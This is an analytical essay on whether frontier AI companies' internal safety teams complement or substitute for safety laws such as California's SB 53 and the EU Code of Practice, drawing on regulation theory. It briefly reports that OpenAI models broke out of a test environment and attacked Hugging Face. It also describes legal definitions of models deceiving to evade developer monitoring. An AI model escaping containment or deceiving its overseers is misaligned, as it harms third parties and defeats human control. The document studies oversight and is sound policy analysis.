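# Internal safety teams and external AI safety mandates: complements or substitutes?

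## Internal safety teams, legal mandates and the two questions about them

Frontier AI companies are the handful of firms that train the most capable general-purpose models. They employ internal safety teams to assess, reduce or report the risks of their own models. Since 2025 they have also faced mandates, which are legally binding safety requirements set from outside the company. California, New York and Illinois have each passed one, and the European Union has its AI Act, with a Code of Practice that explains how to comply.

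Internal safety teams test whether models can help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and the laws require companies to assess much the same risks. People disagree about whether this overlap makes either the teams or the laws redundant, or whether each needs the other.

### What the teams do and who can overrule them

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, details its procedures in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's capacity to speed up AI research). For each, staff write a threat model, an account of how the ability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

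The company uses the threat model to set thresholds. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Staff then run evaluations, which are tests that estimate how close a model is to each threshold. If a model crosses the High threshold, company policy requires tighter security, as well as safeguards against misuse before release. If it reaches Critical, the company must stop further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

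The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. According to OpenAI's announcement of the revised framework, the group can recommend approving a release or ask for more tests or stronger protections. Other safety staff work mainly after release. OpenAI's February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments describes "platform safety" teams that write the usage policies, monitor how models behave in public use and act against violations (OpenAI, 2025).

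OpenAI's safety staff advise executives who also have a product to ship. Leadership can approve or reject the advisory group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees leadership's decisions. The first version of the Preparedness Framework also gave the board the right to reverse those decisions, in a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*.

The two duties can conflict. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. Months later, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with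 other organizations. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reports. It is unclear whether better monitoring would have stopped the breakout, but the exchange shows that the executives put the release schedule first.

Management also decides whether a safety team exists and who is on it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July 2026, weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and gave the work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denies this, saying that the team remains and that research leaders for each risk area report to its head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Nobody disputes that different people are now responsible for different risks, and no outside body had to approve the arrangement.

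Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and one of these, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for METR, the outside research organization that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Korbak says the company told him verbally that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI says it found a pattern of violations of its rules on handling information, and Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the incident. OpenAI has not disclosed the specifics, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

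### What a mandate adds

A company's safety policy lasts as long as management wants it to. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after a model called Astra came near the critical threshold for cyberattacks. The company had added monitoring that requires about 20 percent extra computing, and the rewrite may well make the policy stricter, but OpenAI still decides what goes into the policy it must follow.

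A legal mandate is harder for a company to drop than an internal safety team. California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that train a model with at least 10^26 computing operations, and places heavier requirements on "large" ones, those with yearly revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document on how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. A new chief executive inherits that duty, but the company writes the framework and can revise it, so any particular test in it may not survive a change of management. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its SB 53 document, states that the company expects to update the text as its processes and the rules change.

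A mandate also carries a penalty. Under SB 53 the maximum is $1 million per violation, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for lab staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026). For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, that is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and for a bigger company it is less. Any deterrent effect presumably comes mostly from the publicity around the fine.

Third, a mandate can hold competitors to a common rule. A company that delays a model for an extra month of testing gives its rivals a month's lead, and the safety team that asked for the delay has to justify it to executives. That lead shrinks if the rivals must run the same tests. Current law only partly creates a common rule. Every large developer in California must follow a framework, but each follows its own. In Europe, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice,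 while Meta declined and must show by other means that it complies with the AI Act.

The main events so far are these:

- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, an earlier and more demanding safety bill.
- July 2025: The European Commission publishes the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53.
- December 2025: New York enacts the RAISE Act, a similar law that takes effect in January 2027.
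- July 2026: Illinois enacts SB 315, the first state law to require yearly outside audits of large developers, starting in 2028.
- September 2026: Six companies sign a voluntary safety accord at the White House.

The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), regards the three state laws together as in effect a national framework. The White House accord resembles parts of the Illinois law but is not a mandate. Its signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). They agreed to set up "robust internal controls", bring in an independent external auditor, and have a board committee read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). President Trump called the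 accord "morally binding", but no one announced a way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

### Complements, substitutes and the two questions

Two things are complements if each is worth more when the other is present, like a lock and a key, and substitutes if each is worth less, like two umbrellas for one person.

Suppose that a safety team alone improves safety by 20 points and a law alone improves it by 10. If the two together improve it by 50, the law adds 30 points at a company with a team but only 10 at a company without one, so they are complements. If the two together improve it by 25, the law adds only 5 points at a company with a team, so they are substitutes. The law still improves safety in that case, so a company with a good team should not necessarily be exempt. But the law does less good there than at a company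 without a team, which matters if the law is costly.

The functional question is which of these describes the work itself. Does in-house safety work replace legal requirements, or does it make them workable?

People on both sides start from the fact that companies hold most of the knowledge about these models. Trump used it to defend self-policing, telling reporters that it is "very hard" for outsiders to get into models this complex. One can equally conclude that a law has to work through the insiders and then check them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned in the month he vetoed SB 1047, takes roughly that position. Under the motto "trust but verify", it favors building on industry expertise while setting up independent ways to verify companies' safety claims.

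OpenAI's response to the laws fits either answer. OpenAI (2026) explained that its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, applies relevant parts of its existing Preparedness approach to the new legal requirements, and the same Safety Advisory Group gives advice under both. This could suggest that internal teams and mandates are complements, because the company could comply using the staff and procedures it already had. But if OpenAI mostly wrote up what it was already doing, the law changed little. A team that makes compliance easier does not make the law more valuable unless the law also changes something the team could not change alone, such as whether executives heed a warning about monitoring when a release date is close.

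The political question concerns whether there will be a law at all. Do insiders weaken or strengthen support for legal requirements?

A safety team can make a law less likely to pass simply by existing, because a company can point to it and a legislator may conclude that the problem is in hand. Other voluntary action can also head off legislation, whether or not companies intend it, and the September accord is an obvious candidate. Duball calls it a stopgap in place of federal legislation, which Trump opposes, and Trump praised the "tremendous self-policing" he saw in the industry. But the accord also includes the line that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, so its voluntary steps could later become mandatory.

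Members of a safety team can also speak publicly, which may increase support for legal mandates. The three people whom OpenAI dismissed published a letter urging the company to keep its commitment to embed outside safety auditors. Warnings from people who have worked on the models are hard for legislators to ignore. But the team's existence may reassure the public, so its net effect on support for mandates is not obvious.

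The two questions can have different answers. A law that requires companies to test for dangerous abilities may be impossible to carry out without a safety team to run the tests. But before the vote, legislators may see the same team as evidence that no law is needed. Conversely, a team might do its job so well that a law would add little, while its members' public warnings help the law pass.

The answers to the two questions interact. Using the same made-up numbers, suppose a law has a 60 percent chance of passing, which the existence of safety teams cuts to 30 percent. If team and law are complements, the law would have added 30 points of safety, so the 30-percentage-point drop in its chance of passing lowers expected safety by 9 points. If they are substitutes, the law would have added only 5 points, and the expected loss is 1.5. In both cases the team is still worth having, because the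 20 points it adds on its own exceed the loss. People who believe that laws depend on in-house experts therefore have the most reason to worry that having those experts makes the laws less likely to pass.

### The evidence on each question

Most of the evidence concerns the functional question. Theories of regulation predict when a company's own efforts will support a law and when they will displace it, though rarely by how much. The legal texts show which tasks a law leaves to in-house staff, but staff may not carry them out. Comparing companies' published policies with the legal requirements gives a better idea of what companies actually do, although they write those policies partly for show.

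In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without certain safeguards. OpenAI answered that the model lacked the long-range autonomy that would have made them necessary, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that "internal expert judgments, including from our Safety Advisory Group" had confirmed this. OpenAI thus used its in-house team's opinion as a legal defense. Disputes like this are few and come to light because somebody complained, so they are better evidence of how an arrangement can fail than of how often it does.

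Trials of outside review can show whether auditors and visiting evaluators catch problems that insiders miss, and how much they depend on insiders to find anything. Unlike AI, older industries have decades of accidents, inspections and fines that can be compared with the size and standing of in-house safety departments. How much of that evidence applies to AI depends on how closely a frontier AI lab resembles a chemical plant or a bank.

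The evidence on the political question is thinner. Experiments can isolate cause and effect by telling randomly chosen participants that companies are already acting voluntarily, then comparing their support for regulation with that of the other participants. Most participants in these studies, however, are not lawmakers. The legislative record through December 2026 does cover lawmakers, but each bill passes or fails only once, so nobody can observe how SB 1047 would have fared if California's AI companies had had no safety teams.

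## What theories of regulation predict

Scholars of regulation have long studied what a government should do when companies understand a danger better than it does. Their work draws mostly on food, chemicals, mining and medicines, but it is relevant to both questions about AI safety teams.

### Management-based regulation

A law can intervene at different stages of a company's work. It can prescribe an action, such as fitting a certain filter to a smokestack. It can prescribe a result, such as a maximum level of pollution, and leave the method to the company. Or it can require the company to plan, which means identifying its hazards, deciding how to control them and checking whether the controls work. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) call this third approach "management-based regulation".

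Officials can prescribe an action only if they know what works and the same action will suit most companies for years, and they can prescribe a result only if they can measure it at a reasonable cost. Coglianese and Lazer argue that the case for management-based regulation is strongest when officials can do neither, because companies or their technology vary too much and the harm is hard to measure. Contaminated meat is one of their examples. Inspectors cannot see or smell microbes, and meat sometimes has to ship before the laboratory results arrive.

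Frontier AI fits this description fairly well. The laws aim to prevent rare catastrophes, so a government cannot wait to count how many occur, and the technology changes too fast for a fixed list of safeguards. But there are very few frontier developers, whereas US chemical process safety rules cover more than 25,000 facilities. Coglianese and Lazer say that when there are many firms to regulate, it can be too expensive for officials to approve every plan in advance. With only a handful of companies, a regulator could plausibly read each plan before it took effect.

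*From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, also favors making developers responsible for finding adequate safety practices, because they know more than regulators. It adds that developers need close oversight because their interests diverge from the public's. The paper leaves open whether this divergence is a reason for broad principles or detailed rules, since companies may interpret principles to suit themselves but may also game rules.

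A management-based law depends on people inside the company who can do the planning, and at an AI company those people are the safety team. This is the simplest reason to expect teams and mandates to be complements, but it assumes that the company will plan seriously and then follow the plan.

Coglianese and Lazer model those two decisions. A company first decides whether to plan, at a cost C, without knowing what it will find. It then learns M, its own net payoff from carrying out the plan, which can be negative. Without a law, the company plans only if the payoff it expects, E(M), is greater than C, and carries out the plan only if M is positive. The government can change either decision by penalizing companies that do not plan or do not follow through.

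| Does planning pay for the company? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the law must compel |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, E(M) > C | Yes, M > 0 | Nothing |
| No, E(M) < C | Yes, M > 0 | Planning |
| Yes, E(M) > C | No, M < 0 | Carrying out the plan |
| No, E(M) < C | No, M < 0 | Both |

Coglianese and Lazer think that companies most often lack both incentives. Frontier AI companies may be an exception, since several were testing for dangerous abilities before any law required it. They have more reason to avoid acting on the results when that would mean a delay or an expensive safeguard. This suggests that a law should focus on making companies act on what they find.

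An example from Coglianese and Lazer shows how such a law can backfire. A company sees a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal a way to gain $1 million, so its expected payoff is $100,000, and it plans if planning costs less than that. Suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal a measure that costs $2 million and benefits only the public, and that the law would force the company to carry it out. The expected payoff drops to minus $100,000, so the company is better off not planning.

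An AI developer in that position might write a vaguer threat model or skip a test that could trigger costly safeguards. So a law that holds companies to their own plans has to set a minimum for what the plans cover. It also needs officials who can tell a serious evaluation from a token one.

The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its safety plan, not whether the plan was any good. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, nearly always because the plant had not fully analyzed its hazards. Salmonella in meat and poultry still fell by about 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product, after the rules requiring these plans took effect. Even poorly enforced planning may do some good, although the comparison does not control for other changes in those years.

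Better-trained officials would not solve everything. Coglianese and Lazer point out that the hazards only an insider could find may also be the ones a company can most easily hide. If a safety team finds a dangerous ability that no outside tester would think to look for, the company can leave it out of the plan with little risk of getting caught.

### Enforced self-regulation

One way to deal with hidden hazards is to legally require insiders to report them. Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, proposed that the government make each company write its own safety rules. After hearing from citizens' groups, an agency would approve the rules or send them back as too weak. The company would employ its own inspectors, and the government would mainly check that they were independent and tough. Breaking the company's rules would be illegal.

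Braithwaite based the proposal partly on interviews in the drug industry, where company inspectors were often better placed than the government's. At one Australian plant, inspectors from headquarters came twice a year without warning, usually three at a time, and stayed for more than a week. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year and announced the visit. An American executive said that employees had instructions to answer only the exact questions government inspectors asked, while the company's compliance staff could ask anyone anything.

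But Braithwaite warns that companies better able to police themselves are not necessarily more willing to do so. Without legal pressure, they tend to fix problems when the fix saves money or costs nothing, and to ignore more expensive advice. Braithwaite proposes requiring the head of the compliance staff to tell the regulator whenever management overrules them, and making it a crime not to. Under this scheme, OpenAI's leadership could still reject its Safety Advisory Group's advice, but the regulator would hear about it.

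This would show the regulator which companies often overrule their experts, so it could concentrate its limited staff on those companies. It would also give the experts more bargaining power, because executives would often rather take their advice than face an investigation and bad publicity. A legal duty can also help executives who already want to be careful. Braithwaite cites the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that managers struggle to make workers wear safety helmets until they can say that the government insists on it.

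The scheme depends on the independence of people the company pays. Braithwaite suggests that compliance directors report to the chief executive or a board committee, and that companies tell the regulator when they dismiss one and why. If a similar rule had covered safety researchers, OpenAI would have had to explain its October dismissals to a regulator. Management could still cut a team's budget or make its members' working lives miserable, and Braithwaite concedes that no rule can prevent all of this. But Braithwaite had seen many drug companies where compliance staff often won arguments with executives who wanted to put profit ahead of safety. Those companies already faced government inspectors, so their experience is weak evidence of how a team would fare without a regulator.

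Companies might also write rules that are easy to evade, and their lawyers would probably study the text more closely than any official. Ayres and Braithwaite, who developed the proposal further in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), also worry that a regulator that cooperates closely with companies may end up serving them. To prevent this, they propose bringing public interest groups, such as unions or environmental organizations, into the negotiations and, where feasible, the inspections.

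They also want regulators to start with persuasion and move to increasingly harsh penalties if a company does not respond. In their view, a regulator with a severe penalty in reserve will rarely need to use it. By that standard, California is poorly equipped, since a large AI developer can easily afford SB 53's maximum fine.

### A numerical test for complements

Whether a team and a mandate are complements comes down to one number, the interaction between them:

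interaction = harm avoided with both − harm avoided with the team alone − harm avoided with the mandate alone

Safety teams and mandates are complements if their interaction is positive and substitutes if it is negative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team alone prevents 30 units of harm, a mandate alone prevents 10, and the two together prevent 60. The interaction is 60 − 30 − 10 = +20. If the two together prevented only 35, the interaction would be 35 − 30 − 10 = −5.

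The theories might explain such numbers. A mandate alone does little because a company without experts can produce only a thin plan. A team alone does more, but executives ignore some of its findings. The total could reach 60 if the law made executives act on those findings. It would stay near 35 if executives already followed most of the team's advice, or if the law only required tests the team already ran.

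One part of a law can therefore be a substitute for an internal safety team while another part is a complement. A duty to run evaluations adds little at a company that already runs them. A duty to report overruled warnings potentially adds a lot at a company with a good safety team, but nothing at a company where nobody is qualified to give a warning.

The interaction would be hard to measure because researchers would need to know what a mandate achieves at a frontier developer with no safety staff, and they would struggle to find such a developer. They can more easily check whether a law changed how executives responded to their own safety team's advice.

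### When compliance structures come to define the law

The sociologist Lauren Edelman described how a company's own compliance structures could weaken the law, a more troubling possibility than a law that adds little to a good team. She studied American employers, who responded to the ban on job discrimination in the Civil Rights Act of 1964 by setting up grievance procedures and writing anti-harassment policies. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues found that such structures became symbols of compliance within organizations and then influenced what judges regarded as compliance. They call this process legal endogeneity, meaning that the law takes part of its content from the organizations it is supposed to govern.

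An internal structure can exist without doing much. According to *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's book on such structures, the ones employers created appeared to prohibit discrimination but did little to reduce it. They still helped employers in court. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* analyzes a representative sample of federal discrimination rulings from the 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. It finds that employers fared much better when judges treated the existence of such structures as a sign of fair treatment without examining how they worked. This is a correlation, and judges may have looked less closely at cases that the employee would have lost anyway.

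*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of AI ethics staff at companies, applies Edelman's account to AI. These employees are the first to decide what compliance means and how to achieve it. When a law has few specific requirements, regulators may then accept the resulting committees and documents as evidence that the company complies.

SB 53 looks vulnerable to the problem Edelman describes, since each large developer writes the framework it must follow. In February, OpenAI cited its Safety Advisory Group's judgment to answer the claim that it had broken SB 53. It was asking outsiders to trust an internal structure. The group may well have been right, but on Edelman's account the danger is that a regulator would accept its opinion without checking the reasoning behind it.

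In the invented numbers, suppose that officials treat having a safety team as compliance in itself. The mandate then adds nothing to the team's 30 units, and the interaction is 30 − 30 − 10 = −10. If paperwork for the regulator also led the team to run fewer tests, the total might fall to 25, and the company would be less safe with the law than without it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on how companies try to develop AI responsibly, warns that rules can produce "symbolic documentation" if regulators ignore companies' capacity to carry them out.

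Structures that begin as symbols can become effective. *Minimum Viable Ethics* notes that ethics staff whose efforts look weak to outsiders can seem radical to their colleagues, and a company that hires such people for appearances may find them hard to ignore. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* says it is still an open question when symbolic structures become effective. Braithwaite's reporting duty would probably help, because a regulator that receives a list of overruled warnings learns something about how the company treats its safety team, not only that it has one.

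### Heading off a law

Edelman's account begins after a law has passed. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains how companies can stop one from passing. In its model, consumers can win regulation only by organizing politically, which is costly. Companies can prevent a campaign by voluntarily restraining themselves enough that consumers have too little left to gain from one. This strategy deters political opponents by making them better off, whereas companies normally deter competitors by making it less profitable to enter the market.

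Suppose a law is worth 10 to the public and a campaign for it costs 4. Suppose also that the campaign is certain to succeed and that the law would replace any voluntary effort by the company. Campaigning would leave the public with 10 − 4 = 6, so voluntary effort worth 6 is enough to stop the campaign, because it leaves the public equally well off. If the campaign had only a 50 percent chance of success, voluntary effort worth 2 would be enough. The public would then have 8 to gain from the law, or 4 on average, which only just covers the cost of campaigning.

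If a campaign is certain to succeed but the company has a respected safety team, outsiders may overestimate how often executives follow the team's advice, so that effort worth 3 appears to be worth 6. The campaign then stops at 3, and the public loses the other 3 without knowing it. This can happen even if nobody on the team misleads anyone.

But the team's members can also reduce the cost of a campaign by explaining the risks to legislators, so that campaigners don't have to find or pay for that expertise elsewhere. If their testimony cuts the cost from 4 to 1, the public would gain 9 from campaigning. The company must then offer voluntary effort worth 9 to prevent the campaign, and it may prefer to accept the law.

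Both effects can operate at once. If the team makes effort look twice as valuable as it is and also cuts the cost of the campaign from 4 to 1, the company needs effort that appears to be worth 9 but is really worth 4.5. The public gets less than the 6 it would have had if the team had changed neither how valuable effort looks nor what the campaign costs. Complementarity instead increases what the company must offer. If having a team raises the value of the law from 10 to 14, and people realize this, the company has to offer 10 to stop a campaign that costs 4.

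Maxwell and colleagues tested part of the theory with data on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. They used membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their releases when the threat increased. Something similar may happen in AI. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* reports that, in many of the papers it reviews, companies changed their behavior in anticipation of regulation.

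These findings support the claim that companies respond to the threat of a law, but they do not show that the response prevented one. The companies may also have had other motives. Innes and Sam (2008) list possible reasons for cutting pollution voluntarily, including avoiding lawsuits, boycotts and government inspections. For instance, boycotts could plausibly be more likely where conservation groups have many members.

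Another motive they list would reverse the prediction. A company may cut pollution to encourage a stricter standard that costs its rivals more. An AI developer with a large safety team could likewise benefit from a law that forces competitors to build one. In that case, its voluntary work would make a mandate more likely.

Governments sometimes use voluntary agreements because a law is politically impossible. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) models agreements in which the government offers companies publicity and modest technical help for meeting environmental goals. Earlier papers treated these agreements as a low-cost way to avoid inefficient regulation, but Lyon shows that they may instead be weak tools that governments use when opposition rules out a tax. The White House accord of September 2026 could be an example, since President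 Trump opposed federal legislation anyway. If so, the accord did not prevent a federal law that year, though it could still weaken support for state laws or a later federal one.

### Whether people see the effort and whether it lasts

The model of heading off legislation depends on two facts that theory cannot establish. The first is how much of a company's voluntary effort outsiders can see. A safety team's most valuable work may be a private warning that stops a bad release, which the public never hears about. Outsiders are more likely to see the team's size or a published framework, so a company trying to head off a law has a reason to spend money on these even if other work would prevent more harm. If people notice none of the effort, the team will not reduce support for a law. Experiments on public opinion can help show whether people notice it.

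The other is whether the company can withdraw the effort once the campaign has ended. Suppose it offers effort worth 6, but the public expects a 50 percent chance that it will soon stop. The offer is then worth only 3, and the campaign goes ahead. To prevent it, the company would have to offer effort worth 12, which is more than the law is worth. A company that cannot convince a well-informed public that it will keep up the effort may be unable to prevent a campaign.

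If the public does believe the promise, how far the company can later cut its effort depends on the cost of a second campaign. If that would also cost 4, the company cannot let its effort fall below 6 without bringing the campaigners back. But if supporters have moved on to other causes and a second campaign would cost 7, the company can cut its effort to 3.

Safety teams are easier to cut than most pollution equipment, and OpenAI needed no outside approval to reorganize its preparedness work. However, a dismissed researcher can testify. If that testimony lowered the cost of a second campaign to 1, the company would have to offer 9 to stop it, more than it provided before the cuts.

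## What the laws require of in-house safety staff

A company can cut its voluntary safety work once the pressure for a law has eased. The laws of 2025 and 2026 turn some of that work into a legal duty. Much of the required work is possible only for insiders, because they have the unreleased model, the test results and the logs of how employees use the model. But the laws differ in how precisely they describe this work, and so in how much they let the company decide.

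### SB 53 and the self-written framework

California's law concerns catastrophic risk, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a copy of the signed text, defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, that commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or that evades the control of its developer or user.

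A large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes its approach to ten topics. For example, the developer must explain how it defines and tests for dangerous abilities, how it chooses safeguards based on the results, and how staff review the results and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy) and the "internal governance practices" that make sure employees do all this.

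SB 53 lists the topics a company's framework must cover but lets the company decide what to say about each. One topic is the use of third parties to assess risks, and a company could apparently comply by explaining that it rarely uses them. The requirement to follow the framework is stricter. A company that promises a test in its framework and then skips it breaks the law, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

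The company must review the framework every year and has 30 days to publish and justify any material change. It could therefore loosen a rule, release a model under the new rule the next day and explain the change three weeks later. That would carry some risk, because SB 53 also bans materially misleading statements about compliance with the framework, and the old version still on the company's website might count as one.

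When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These internal-use summaries are confidential and can cover unreleased models.

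Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model is reportable only if it leads to death or injury.

One kind of incident occurs when a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It doesn't require physical harm, but the deception must occur outside a test that staff designed to provoke it. Someone on staff has to notice the behavior, decide whether it was deceptive and judge how much the risk has grown, because no official could recognize such an incident from outside the company.

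Large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million if they violate their framework, fail to report an incident or make a misleading statement. Only the state attorney general can sue to collect it. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty section does not apply to them.

### Employees who report a danger

SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these "covered employees" for disclosing a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem. They are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report, even if it turns out to be wrong.

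Covered employees have fairly strong protection. An employee who sues over a dismissal must show that the disclosure more likely than not contributed to it. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. The court can order temporary relief during the case and make the company pay the legal fees of an employee who wins.

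Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees. Anyone who uses it receives monthly updates on the company's investigation. Officers and directors see the reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter, except where a report accuses one of them. The channel could help a researcher whose manager has been withholding a warning, since directors would eventually see it. On a team of eight people, though, the details of a report may reveal who wrote it.

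Most employees fall outside this group. Suppose a biology evaluator and a product engineer learn that a model can help someone build a weapon, and that the company's framework allows its release anyway. The evaluator can take this to the attorney general under SB 53, but the engineer is not a covered employee. Kodama and Chen explain that a general California law protects all employees in the state who report a violation of a statute. That law would protect the engineer for reporting a broken promise or a misleading statement, but the company may not have broken any law by releasing the model.

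The list of recipients is also short and excludes journalists and outside evaluators, although an evaluator may be best able to understand a technical warning. Contractors who test models for a developer probably lack the special protection too, because they are not employees.

These rules depend on the company having safety staff. A developer that made nobody responsible for catastrophic risk would have no covered employees, and the attorney general would be unlikely to hear from anyone who understood the danger. If a company breaks up its safety team but gives the work to others, those people become covered employees.

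### The European Code of Practice

The AI Act's safety rules bind companies whose most capable models reach 10^25 training operations, a tenth of California's threshold, unless the EU grants an exemption. The Code of Practice is much more specific than SB 53 about the people who do the work. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the relevant text, allocates responsibility in Measure 8.1:

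- A board committee or an independent body oversees how the company manages risk.
- Executives who run activities such as research or product development manage the risks that those activities create.
- Another executive, who has no responsibility for research or products, monitors the process and has charge of risk assessments.
- Someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board whether the whole arrangement is adequate.

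A company that follows this model is presumed to have met the measure, but it may choose a different structure. The third item matters most to a safety team, because the executive in charge of its assessments would not also be responsible for shipping a product.

Measure 8.2 of the Code requires the company's governing bodies to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible for risk. The amounts must be "appropriate" to the risk, but the Code gives no figures.

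Under Measure 8.3 of the Code, companies commit to promoting a healthy risk culture. The Code gives independent risk staff and suitable incentives to estimate risk correctly as examples of such a culture, though Kodama and Chen list them as requirements. Other examples are anonymous surveys showing that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who take their concerns to the authorities. A company that punished its risk staff for bad news would struggle to claim a healthy culture, but a regulator would have to argue from the circumstances that the culture was unhealthy.

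Appendix 3.4 sets firmer rules for evaluation teams. Teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk. A doctorate in a relevant field, equivalent experience, or three years of work in the field would indicate this. Teams must also have adequate access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, because refusals may prevent evaluators from seeing what the model can do. They also need enough computing power, engineering support and time.

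The Code says that giving evaluation teams at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and testing methods. This is an example rather than a fixed minimum, so a company can defend a shorter period. But before release, the company must write a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these rules, describing the access and other resources the evaluation team received. A team leader who gets eight days can point out to executives that the company will have to account for this to a regulator. When OpenAI's employees complained about monitoring, they could not use the Code to make this argument unless the same models were also going to be released in Europe.

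Appendix 3.5 requires companies to bring in qualified independent evaluators in addition to their own teams. They do not need to if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one they have already assessed. They are also exempt if they searched early and found nobody qualified, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Unlike SB 53, the Code also regulates the release decision. A company may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. The company sets the criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them to the AI Office. For the main risks, these criteria must include measurable levels of ability, at least one of which the model has not reached.

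The Code gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm, such as damage to health or property. If someone steals a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, a company that follows the Code must tell the AI Office within five days, while SB 53 does not require an incident report.

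### Signatories and enforcement in Europe

Besides OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, signatories of the Code include Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, according to the Code's text as reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

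The Commission's guidelines, which Kodama and Chen quote, suggest that a company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, compare its own measures with those in the Code through a gap analysis. Such a company may also get more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about how it complies. That means more work for in-house staff, who would have to explain a system of their own design instead of following a known template.

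During the first year of the rules, the AI Office received information from companies and held informal talks with them. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had formal powers to investigate and penalize companies, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reports. The Commission still describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that these talks may intensify, and that the AI Office can use its formal powers if the talks do not resolve its concerns.

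Such talks depend heavily on the safety team, because only the people who ran an evaluation can explain why they chose a particular test or how hard they tried to get the model to succeed at it.

### Changes in New York and Illinois

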